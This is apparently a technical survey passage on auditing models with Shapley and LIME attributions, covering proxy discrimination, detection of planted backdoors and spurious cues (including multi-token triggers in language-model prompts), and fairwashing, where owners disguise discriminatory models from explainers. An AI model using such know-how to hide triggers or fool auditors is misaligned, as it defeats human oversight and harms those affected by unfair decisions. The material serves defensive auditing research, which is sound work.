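Mougan and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial cases. When the model used a feature correlated with the protected attribute, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the data contained that feature but the target did not depend on it, the AUC stayed near 0.5. Inspectors given the raw inputs produced false positives in the second test, because the data differed between groups whether or not the model used the difference. In the inspector's results on US census data, education was a strong source of differences between racial groups and weekly working hours were a weaker one.

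A model that uses any feature whose distribution differs between groups will normally fail this test, so the moving company's lifting requirement and the postcode rule would both fail. A failure gives the auditor a list of features to investigate but doesn't establish that any of them is a problem.

Mougan and colleagues also show that even a conditional value of zero for the protected attribute does not rule out a link between group and output. Let a feature $X$ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the protected attribute be $X^2$, and let the model's score be $X$. Someone in group 4 is equally likely to score 2 or −2, and someone in group 1 is equally likely to score 1 or −1, so the expected score is zero in both groups and the attribution of group is zero for everybody. But if the lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. An auditor could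 detect this difference by explaining the decision instead of the score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the general result that, for a linear model, a zero for the protected attribute rules out a link between group and output if the features are independent, but not if they are dependent.

### Letting the protected attribute move its proxies

The methods described so far give no credit to the protected attribute itself when the model doesn't use it as an input. In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measure its indirect influence by rebuilding the data so that changing someone's sex, for example, also changes the features associated with it.

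1. Train a network to compress each person's data into a short code, while a rival network tries to guess the person's sex from the code. Training continues until the rival can do no better than chance.
2. Train another network to rebuild the original data from the code and the person's sex.
3. Feed the rebuilt data to the audited model. The chain as a whole now has two kinds of input, the code and sex.
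4. Run SHAP on the chain. The attribution of sex includes whatever reaches the model through proxies.

One test of the disentangled audit used a model that adds two numbers, $x$ and $y$, on data that also contained copies such as $2x$ and $x^2$. Ordinary SHAP assigned influence only to $x$ and $y$. With a perfect code built by hand, the disentangled audit assigned equal influence to $x$ and its copies and none to unrelated noise. With a code learned by networks, the results were less even, and the audit assigned some influence to noise in cases where the rebuilt data had changed the model's prediction. On census data, the audit found substantially more influence of sex on predicted income than ordinary SHAP did.

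Marx and colleagues report error measures with the attributions, and an auditor should ask for them. One measure divides the rival network's error by the error from always guessing the average. A ratio below 1 means the code still contains information about sex, so the audit may understate the influence of sex. This happened for some rare categories in the census data, including ones an auditor might care about. The attributions also don't add up to the model's output, because each feature needs its own code and its own chain.

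Causal variants of Shapley values require the auditor to state how the features affect each other in the world. Janzing and colleagues avoided this requirement by treating the columns only as inputs to a program. Taufiq and colleagues explain that Heskes and colleagues (2020) instead consider setting a real-world feature and letting its effects spread to the others. The result for the postcode model depends on which causal relationships the auditor assumes.

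| Assumption | Attribution of group | Attribution of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership affects where people live | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Something else affects both, and neither affects the other | 0 | 0.50 |
| Group affects postcode, and only orders with causes first count | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The last row uses the rule from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which drops every order that puts an effect before its cause. It gives group 0.30 for members of A and −0.30 for members of B, so the difference is the full gap of 0.60. The same holds for any model if group always comes first, so the auditor learns no more from group's attribution than from comparing approval rates. The data are identical in all three rows, so the auditor cannot choose between them by collecting more data about who lives where.

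### Do conditional values blame the innocent?

The strongest experimental case for conditional values in proxy audits comes from Frye and colleagues. They trained a neural network on 13 features of about 49,000 people in the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then produced a second version that no longer responded to sex but had the same accuracy and made the same prediction in 98.5 per cent of cases. Averaged over the data, the marginal value of sex was zero for the second version, while the conditional values were similar for both versions.

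Frye and colleagues describe the marginal result as a failure, because the two models have the same gender bias. In a nearly identical experiment, Begley and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Frye paper, call a zero attribution for sex correct, because the output no longer depends on that column. Both descriptions are fair, since the zero correctly indicates that the model doesn't read sex, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model's decisions no longer follow sex.

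A familiar objection to conditional values is that they also credit features the model never uses. The moving company's system uses only lifting ability and does not take sex as an input, but with the numbers above, sex would have a conditional attribution of 0.15. An auditor who reported this as reliance on sex would be falsely accusing the company.

Frye and colleagues reply that conditional values measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature, whichever column supplies it. This is the relevant kind of dependence for a proxy audit, because a lender that replaces race with postcode still uses the information about race that postcode carries. The reply succeeds as long as the auditor reports from a conditional value only that knowing an applicant's sex changes the expected decision, not that the model uses sex.

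Even on that reading, the size of the attribution is a poor guide. Suppose the lender's data contain a second column with the same information as postcode, such as the nearest branch. Group membership then changes the expected decision only if it comes before both columns, which happens in a third of the orders, so its attribution falls from 0.15 to 0.10. With nine such columns it falls to 0.03, although the model, the applicants and the 60-point gap have not changed. An auditor who treated anything below 0.05 as harmless would therefore clear the lender only because its data contained more proxies.

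Most of this evidence is also narrow. Datta, Sen and Zick; Begley and colleagues; Marx and colleagues; and Frye and colleagues all used the same extract of census data. It includes marital and relationship status, which are unusually strong proxies for sex. None of their census experiments involved a real lender's or insurer's decisions.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent test in this area, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois without using attributions. To look for proxies, they fitted two regressions to each insurer's prices, one with only the permitted rating factors and one that also included the protected attribute. If a rating factor's coefficient shifts when the protected attribute is added, that factor had been carrying some of the attribute's information.

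The standard formula for judging such a shift flagged none of the insurers. It overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both describe the same prices. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it also exceeded the threshold Huang and Hooker had set for a substantial effect. Prices were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not a definitive audit of any insurer, because the data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers and the protected attribute was an estimate.

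Insurance researchers have also tried to measure proxy effects for individual customers. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) defines a policyholder's proxy vulnerability as the difference between a premium that ignores the sensitive variable and one that takes it into account. This difference measures, in money, how far the permitted variables act as a proxy for the sensitive one. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu use Aumann-Shapley attributions, a version of the Shapley value for continuous changes, to split a feature's effect on the price into a direct part and a part due to its role as a proxy. An ordinary attribution for postcode mixes the two parts, so their method is closer to what an auditor needs.

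If a model uses several correlated proxies, retraining it may change which one ranks first, as with any correlated features. Caraker and colleagues add that conditional Shapley values do not prevent this when the features have equal causal effects.

### What a proxy finding needs

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues say a model uses a proxy only if the proxy is strongly associated with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the model's output. A nonzero marginal attribution can establish the influence. To measure the association, the auditor needs to know or estimate the group membership of each applicant in a representative sample. Estimating introduces errors, and Huang and Hooker cite work showing that using inferred race can bias the measured disparity.

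Lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists according to their correlation with protected attributes. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a framework for finding proxies, notes that nobody has settled where the thresholds should lie for different groups. A correlated feature with a large attribution may also be harmless. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues imagine a bank that approves applicants from two zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly black, and rejects applicants from two others, again one mostly white and one mostly black. Zip code determines every decision and predicts race well, but the decisions are unrelated to race. The attributions are the same for both racial groups, so comparing them would clear the bank of using zip code as a proxy for race.

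They also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of natural requirements for proxy use. Their own definition is based on finding a step inside the program whose result stands in for the protected attribute, so applying it requires access to the code. A person must still judge whether each use is acceptable. US courts, for instance, have not treated hairstyle as a proxy for race even when the two are highly correlated.

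That judgement usually depends on why the feature predicts the outcome. Suppose 8 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B default on their loans, wherever they live. Because group B makes up a larger share of postcode 2, the default rate is 10.4 per cent in postcode 1 and 17.6 per cent in postcode 2. Postcode therefore predicts default overall but not within either group, and the lender would have no reason to use it except as a stand-in for group. If default rates had differed between postcodes within each group, the lender could argue for using it. The model's attributions could be identical in both cases, so the auditor needs repayment records as well as group membership.

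## Can attributions reveal a backdoor or another planted flaw?

A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, and an auditor may never come across such an input. SHAP and LIME can show the trigger's effect only if some of the altered inputs they send to the model contain it. By contrast, if a lender uses postcode as a proxy for race, this affects a large share of its applicants, so an auditor who explains a few hundred decisions will normally see postcode among the attributions.

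### A model with one trigger

Suppose a model gives every loan applicant an approval score of 0.1, except that anyone who asks for exactly $7,413 gets 1. Only the requested amount affects the output, so every other column has a marginal Shapley value of zero. The attribution of the requested amount is the applicant's score minus the average score in the background data.

| Background rows with the trigger | Average score | Attribution for a clean applicant | Attribution for an applicant with the trigger |
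|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 per cent | 0.109 | −0.009 | 0.891 |

If nobody in the background data asked for $7,413, a clean applicant's attribution is exactly 0, as it would be in a model without a backdoor. Evaluating more coalitions cannot change this, because no composite input contains the trigger. An applicant who did ask for that amount has an attribution of 0.9, which an auditor would almost certainly notice.

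When 1 per cent of the background rows contain the trigger, every clean applicant gets −0.009, which is as easy to overlook as the effect of the rare nationality in the earlier example. An auditor can learn more by saving the separate outputs before SHAP averages them. With 100 background rows, 99 of the composite inputs with an unknown sum return 0.1 and one returns 1, and the auditor can look up the row that produced the 1. In a real model, one high output may not stand out so clearly, because scores vary for many reasons.

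### When composite inputs set off the trigger

A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary values. Suppose the model returns 1 if features A and B are both 1, and 0.1 otherwise. In the background data, half the rows have A = 1 and B = 0, and the other half have A = 0 and B = 1. No real applicant has the trigger, so they all score 0.1. The table shows how SHAP would explain the score of an applicant with A = 1 and B = 0, with each input written as (A, B).

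| Features known | Inputs that SHAP tries | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| A only | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.55 |
| B only | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.1 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0.1 |

Feature A adds 0.45 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.225. Feature B adds nothing when it comes first and subtracts 0.45 when it comes second, so its attribution is −0.225. The two attributions sum to zero because the applicant's score is average. The nonzero marginal values show that the model uses both features, which gives the auditor a reason to investigate even though the model gives every real applicant the same score.

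Here a composite input exposes the backdoor, although such inputs distorted explanations in the outlier test by Frye and colleagues. Conditional Shapley values would miss the backdoor by giving both features zero, because that combination of values never occurs in the data.

The auditor needs some luck, however, because the explained applicant must already have one half of the trigger and the other half must be common in the background rows. An applicant with (0, 0) gets zero for both features. If a share $b$ of the background rows has B = 1, the attributions are $0.45b$ and $-0.45b$, or less than 0.005 in size when $b$ is 1 per cent. A composite input normally combines only two people, so a trigger made of values from three different people would never appear.

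### Locating a trigger in a suspicious input

An auditor who already has an input on which the model behaved strangely can use attributions to find the part of the input responsible. Discovering a backdoor from clean data is much harder. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that any method that studies a model through a data set can describe the model's behaviour only for features that the data contain.

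Most tests with planted triggers involve the easier task of locating a trigger that is already in the input. Researchers plant a backdoor in an image classifier, add the trigger to an image and check whether the attributions highlight it. They know where the trigger is, so they can tell whether the attributions are correct.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven methods on 36 backdoored image classifiers. LIME was one of the seven, and none of the others computed Shapley values. Half of the classifiers responded to a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. Each of the rest had eight triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. For each explained image, Lin and colleagues drew a box around the region that a method highlighted, and then took two measurements:

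- Overlap: the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1.
- Recovery rate: how often the classifier returned to the right label after the researchers replaced the contents of the box with the same part of the original image.

LIME had the best or joint-best recovery rate for 8 of the 18 classifiers with a grey square and 14 of the 18 with several triggers. It restored the right label in 86 to 98 per cent of images with the smallest squares, but in only 60 to 81 per cent with the largest. Its boxes fitted loosely, with an average overlap between 0.31 and 0.57 for the grey squares. A box that is much too large can still restore the label, so a method can do well on recovery and badly on overlap. An auditor usually has no clean original to restore from, so a loose box is less useful in an audit than in these tests.

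Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on two image networks. The methods included LIME and three based on Shapley values: KernelSHAP; Shapley value sampling, which averages over random feature orders; and GradientSHAP, which relies on the model's gradients. The researchers added a patch of 64 by 64 pixels to 100 images and measured the correlation between each method's attributions and the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the model.

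Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This simple method covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. On average, LIME and Shapley value sampling did modestly better than the edge detector, while KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP did no better than it.

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity if they treat absent pixels the same way. A gap between their results therefore suggests sampling error or different settings, and is little evidence about Shapley values themselves. Casper and colleagues used the methods off the shelf, and a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, each a possible player. An auditor who wants Shapley values for an image would do better to group the pixels into a few dozen patches.

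Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the test by Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the prediction. Their benchmark, BackX, is meant to give stronger assurance that the trigger caused the change. It leaves out SHAP and LIME because they consider such methods unreliable and computationally intensive, so it ranks nine other methods based on gradients or on a network's internal activity.

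Two of their results still matter to an auditor. More visible triggers were not easier to locate, so when a method finds an obvious patch, the patch's visibility may not be the reason. The results also changed with choices that reports often omit, such as whether to ignore the sign of an attribution and whether to explain a probability or the raw score behind it.

Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong links between input and output. Accidental flaws may create weaker links, so there is little reason to expect that a method that struggles to locate a planted patch will find these flaws.

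### Triggers in text

For a language model, the players are the prompt's tokens, which are words or parts of words. The auditor must first choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the strange reply that raised suspicion. A coalition is a version of the prompt that keeps some tokens and deletes the rest.

Suppose this probability is 1 if the prompt contains all $m$ tokens of a trigger phrase and 0.1 otherwise. The trigger tokens play identical parts, so by symmetry each receives

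$$\phi = \frac{0.9}{m}$$

and every other token receives zero. A single-token trigger gets 0.9, but each token in a ten-token phrase gets only 0.09. In a real prompt, where other tokens also affect the reply, these small attributions could easily disappear among the rest. Adding up the attributions of neighbouring tokens brings back the 0.9, much as adding up one-hot columns brings back the full effect of race.

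How an auditor samples the coalitions also matters. If LIME deletes each token with a probability of one half, a ten-token trigger survives intact in only one altered prompt out of 1,024 on average, or about five in a sample of 5,000. Averaging over random orders avoids this problem because every order assigns the whole 0.9 to whichever trigger token is added last, and so provides evidence about the trigger.

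Estimating Shapley values takes many model runs. One random order of a 500-token prompt takes about 500 runs, so 50 orders take about 25,000. Splitting the prompt into 25 sentences and scoring each one as a unit reduces this to about 1,250 runs. The auditor can then examine the individual tokens in the most suspicious sentence.

When a prompt lacks the trigger, deleting tokens almost never creates it, so every token's attribution for the planted behaviour is zero and the backdoor stays hidden. The rare exception is when deletion brings separated words together. If the trigger is "open gate", for example, removing "the" from "open the gate" creates it. Casper and colleagues cite studies that used attributions to guide searches for text that makes a language model fail, but these were local searches, which start from text the researcher already has.

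### Detecting a backdoor from clean images

The loan model with one trigger is an exact rule, and its response to clean applicants shows no trace of the trigger. In a trained neural network, however, learning a trigger can also change how the network processes ordinary images. Some detectors use attributions as input when searching for such changes. They don't need triggered images, but they do need access to the model's internals.

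Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, look for an output class whose attributions differ from those of the other classes.

1. For each clean image and each class, compute a heatmap from the gradient of that class's score. The heatmap shows which pixels would raise the score.
2. Measure how much of the image the heatmap covers, how smooth it is and how little it changes from one image to the next. A backdoor's target class should have a compact, smooth heatmap that stays nearly the same.
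3. Combine the three measures into one number per class.
4. Divide each class's distance from the median by the typical distance of the classes. Report a backdoor if the result for an unusually low class exceeds 2.

The detector identified the right target class in all 20 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, with scores from 3.04 to 4.03. A clean classifier scored 1.34. For handwritten digits, the backdoored classifiers scored at least 3.64 and a clean one scored 1.77, not far below the threshold. The reported results include only one clean classifier for each data set, so they give little idea of how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

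Huang and colleagues' detector needed to combine the measures. When it used only the stability of the heatmap from image to image, it flagged the correct class but also two classes without a backdoor. When it used only the heatmap's coverage or only its smoothness, it flagged nothing. The method took 54 seconds for the 43 traffic-sign classes, about a tenth of the time that an established detector needed to reconstruct possible triggers.

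Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, calculate attributions for a network's neurons instead of the input pixels. They found that the neurons that respond to a trigger also contribute to the target class on clean images. Their detector identifies the neurons that would push a clean image towards each class the network did not choose, then raises the activity of those neurons step by step. Accuracy falls sharply after only a few neurons are raised in a backdoored network, but more gradually in a clean one. A second model, trained on many networks known to be backdoored or clean, classifies the resulting accuracy curves.

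Sikka and colleagues evaluated the detector on about 3,900 networks in four collections. Its AUC was 0.95 on simple digit classifiers (guessing would give 0.5) and 0.72 on the hardest collection, which had more varied networks and triggers. The AUC was also 0.95 for triggers that worked on images of every class, but only 0.55 for triggers that worked on images of one class. An auditor could therefore put little weight on a negative result unless any backdoor was known to work on every class.

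These attributions came from gradient methods, and Sikka and colleagues left Shapley values for future work. Their detector also needs hundreds of labelled networks for training. An outside auditor who can only query a lender's model cannot use the detector. Neither can an auditor with full access if no such collection exists for that kind of model.

### Shapley values for neurons

Shapley values can also measure how much each neuron contributes to a known or suspected backdoor. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) treats the neurons as players and defines $v(S)$ as the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the backdoor's target class when only the neurons in $S$ are active. A neuron gets a high Shapley value if removing it tends to disable the backdoor.

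Calculating $v$ requires triggered images, which the defender does not initially have. For each class, Guan and colleagues therefore first search for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, they suspect a backdoor and use that change as a substitute for the trigger.

They then remove neurons in random orders and record how much the success rate falls each time. Since the rate usually falls sharply after a few removals, they stop going through an order once it drops below a threshold such as 20 per cent. They also place neurons with high estimates near the front of later orders, so that these neurons are measured most often. With 50 orders, 46 of the 50 highest-ranked neurons were among the top 70 in a calculation with 5,000 orders.

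Removing about 1 per cent of the neurons reduced the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 1 per cent in all ten tests, including two in which the trigger differed from image to image. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points in every test. The method needed only one clean image per class. On traffic signs, reconstructing the trigger took 671 seconds and estimating the Shapley values took another 586.

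These results are much better than those for pixels, largely because the value function measures the backdoor directly. But the search for small changes had already indicated a backdoor before Guan and colleagues computed any Shapley values. If they had measured the success rate on clean images from other classes, it would have been close to zero for the full network, leaving almost nothing to divide among the neurons. They leave finding backdoor neurons from clean data to future work.

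### Spurious cues that the auditor does not know about

A model can also pick up a flaw from its training data by accident. For instance, a classifier may learn to recognise a disease from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. The tag is a spurious cue, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. Like a trigger, it can change the output on its own, and the auditor may not know what to look for.

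Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues (a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue moved more than 85 per cent of images from other classes to the class linked with the cue, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent. They compared heatmaps from flawed and normal classifiers on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. All four attribution methods they tested relied on gradients, so the results are only indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME.

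When an image contained the tag, the flawed classifiers' heatmaps usually highlighted it. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a 2021 study of text classifiers that Adebayo and colleagues cite, also found that detection depended on the task and the kind of cue.

The tests also produced false alarms. Heatmaps from normal classifiers often highlighted the tag too, although it hardly affected their predictions. These heatmaps' similarity to the one expected from a flawed classifier ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Adebayo and colleagues call scores of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and scores above 0.75 high. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag should therefore remove it from the image and check whether the output changes.

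Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag do not reveal the flaw, but their figures are less clear-cut. With three of the four methods, the heatmaps of flawed and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak by the paper's own standard. The flaw apparently changed the heatmaps, but an auditor looking at one classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and the heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

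Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether a machine could use such differences. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another model to tell from a heatmap which kind of classifier it came from, and tested this model on classifiers it had not seen. The heatmaps were made with Integrated Gradients, not SHAP or LIME.

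The second model was right for 72 to 83 per cent of heatmaps on one set of shapes and 99 to 100 per cent on the other. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. On the easier set, the model was almost always right even for images that had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the flaw in those heatmaps.

They also found a weakness in the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In an artificial test of detecting a known cue, a perfect heatmap scored 1, but a heatmap of random noise scored 0.965. High similarity scores may therefore be weak evidence of what a heatmap shows.

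The favourable results depend on knowing the cue in advance, which limits their use in an audit. Cardozo and colleagues trained a detector for each cue on 70 flawed and 70 normal classifiers. An auditor with suitable training data could do the same for a flaw they already suspect, but the experiment does not show that a detector trained on one cue would recognise another.

### Do people notice the flaw?

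In many audits, a person has to read the attributions and decide whether something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well people do this with LIME in 2016, using a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible influence. After seeing the image patches that LIME identified as important, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

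Snow is easy to recognise, though, and the students saw it in the images they were judging. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. They saw explanations from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based attribution method, or from one of two methods that do not attribute outputs to input features, except for a control group that saw only the predictions.

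For flawed classifiers, the median recommendation was 4 in the control group and 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not they knew about the cues. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifiers. The only group that rejected them, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and saw a direct measurement of how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts, including the planted ones.

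Some tools need no triggered data because they generate pictures designed to set off the backdoor. Casper and colleagues showed such pictures to people in a survey of 1,000 participants and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. On average, participants chose correctly no more than half the time with any single tool. None of the tools worked when the trigger was a change in the style of the whole image, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin.

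## What does a clean report prove if the model's owner wants to pass?

The researchers in those tests planted flaws but did not try to keep attributions from revealing them, whereas an owner who wants to pass an audit might. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that classifiers could decide on race or sex alone while their explanations mostly pointed to other features. LIME was easier to mislead than SHAP. Laberge and colleagues found that an owner can also mislead an auditor by choosing the background sample that SHAP uses.

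Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a narrower original definition from 2019, which was presenting a substitute model that makes nearly the same predictions as the unfair one but has fair-looking explanations. The survey also cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

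### What the two possible results are worth

How much a clean report should reassure an auditor depends on how often a discriminating model would get one. Suppose one model in five discriminates, and a fair model gets a clean report 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a discriminating model gets one 10 per cent of the time if its owner is honest, but 95 per cent of the time if its owner falsifies the explanations.

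| Owners of discriminating models who falsify | Chance of discrimination after a clean report | Chance of discrimination after a suspect feature ranks high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 82% |
| Half | 12% | 70% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

A clean report is weak evidence of fairness when the owner controls the model, the data or the explainer. If half the owners of discriminatory models falsify their reports, a clean report lowers the chance of discrimination only from 20 to 12 per cent, while a high-ranking suspect feature still raises it to 70 per cent. A high ranking warrants investigation because an owner who wants to pass has no reason to make race look important. The auditor can't work out from past audits how many owners falsify, because a successful falsification looks the same as an honest pass.

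### When interests conflict

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations suit cooperative settings but fail in adversarial ones. When a developer debugs a model, or a company builds a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But when an applicant wants to contest a loan refusal, the bank benefits from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

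The argument starts from why people want explanations, which is to decide whether to trust a system or to act, for example by contesting a decision or improving their chances next time. A false explanation serves neither purpose. When people deal with each other repeatedly, the person explaining has a reason to be truthful, because a lie would damage trust later. A refused applicant, however, usually gets one explanation and cannot test it.

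Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot solve this by requiring the bank to give the true explanation, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, only different summaries of its behaviour. The owner can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, because many models perform about equally well, the model itself.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, show how much choice an owner can have. For German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In another comparison, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression. An owner could pick the most convenient explanation without stating anything false.

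In 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Bordt and colleagues concluded that if the final law demanded strong explanations of high-risk systems, owners would have to use models simple enough to interpret directly. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

### What if the auditor makes the choices?

The auditor could choose the method, the background data and the settings, and run the explainer independently. This would take away three of the owner's four choices. For example, the owner could no longer hide that the model uses sex as a feature by comparing a refused woman only with other women.

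But the owner would still choose the model. Slack and colleagues got their result with standard versions of LIME and SHAP, which any outside auditor could have run. Good settings can't rule out such a result, because both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs that match no real applicant.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that the owner's explanations are "useless" to an auditor who can query the model, and that the auditor should instead test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates on data the auditor has chosen.

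This claim is too strong when the auditor computes the attributions. Datta, Sen and Zick showed that attributions can trace a gap in approval rates to particular columns. In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues found experimentally that explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although their worst-case results were pessimistic. They left incorrect explanations to future work, so an auditor can't count on the same reduction when the owner is dishonest.

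Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Their argument is strongest against explanations supplied by the owner. If the owner also discloses the source code and training data, an auditor can rule out some kinds of manipulation, but would still find it hard to object to the owner's choice of one accurate model over another.

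Some auditors, such as groups of customers, can't query the model freely and can only check whether the decisions and explanations they have received are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how much data this takes. They treat an explanation as a simple rule plus a region around the applicant where the rule should match the model. To test the rule, the auditor needs the model's decisions for other people in that region, and the smaller the region's share of the population, the more data the auditor has to collect.

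With many features, the regions are often far too small. If there are 20 independent, evenly spread features and a region covers half the range of each, it contains about one person in a million ($1/2^{20} \approx 0.000001$). Even with data on 10,000 people, almost every region would contain only the applicant.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations in this way, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their analysis covers LIME but not Shapley values, which don't specify a region where the explanation applies. They also warn that passing the check wouldn't by itself establish trust, because an explanation can match the model within its region and still be misleading.

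### Comparing decisions on real and perturbed inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by sending it altered cases, called perturbed inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a way to detect deception and repair the explanations. In their setting, the auditor can query the model but sees only its final decisions, and the owner doesn't know which explainer the auditor is using or when the audit takes place.

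1. Collect realistic cases, record the model's decision on each, and set a tenth of them aside.
2. To score a case, find its 15 nearest neighbours among the remaining real cases. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance to the farthest neighbour with the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest neighbour with a different one. The score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

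3. Score the real cases that were set aside, then score perturbed versions of them.
4. Compare the two sets of scores. The measure is the difference between the areas under their cumulative distribution curves, which amounts to the average score of the real cases minus that of the perturbed ones. Report deception if the difference reaches a threshold.
5. To repair an explanation, discard the perturbed inputs with low scores, generate replacements until there are enough, and run LIME or SHAP on those.

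If $d_{\text{same}}$ is 2 and $d_{\text{other}}$ is 6, the score is 0.75. The score is near 1 when the decision fits the model's decisions for similar real people, and near 0 when it doesn't. Step 5 therefore removes an unrealistic input only if the model's decision on it differs from its decisions on nearby real cases.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on three data sets. The disguised models decided by race on COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants in Florida; by sex on German Credit; and by the white share of the population on Communities and Crime, which describes US communities. The table shows the difference from step 4, with two figures where there were two disguised versions.

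| Data set | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguised | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every disguised model without a false alarm, but with LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. The tabular version of LIME adds random noise to a case's values, which makes its inputs less realistic than SHAP's. With LIME, even an undisguised model makes many decisions that look out of place.

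LIME's margin is too narrow to rely on. Its figures for the undisguised COMPAS model and the disguised Communities and Crime models differed by only 0.01, and each figure had a standard deviation of 0.01 over ten trials. Carmichael and Scheirer also knew which models were disguised when they reported the range of successful thresholds. An auditor would have to set the threshold for a new model without knowing whether it was disguised.

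Discarding low-scoring inputs repaired most of the explanations. In one COMPAS test with LIME, a measure of how well the explanation identified the features in use fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under the disguise and returned to 0.31 after the repair. In one Communities and Crime test, the repair moved the sensitive feature into second place more often, but not into first. The method needed little data. On COMPAS, scoring was hardly worse with a tenth of the cases, and the detection result stabilised after about 1,000 perturbed inputs.

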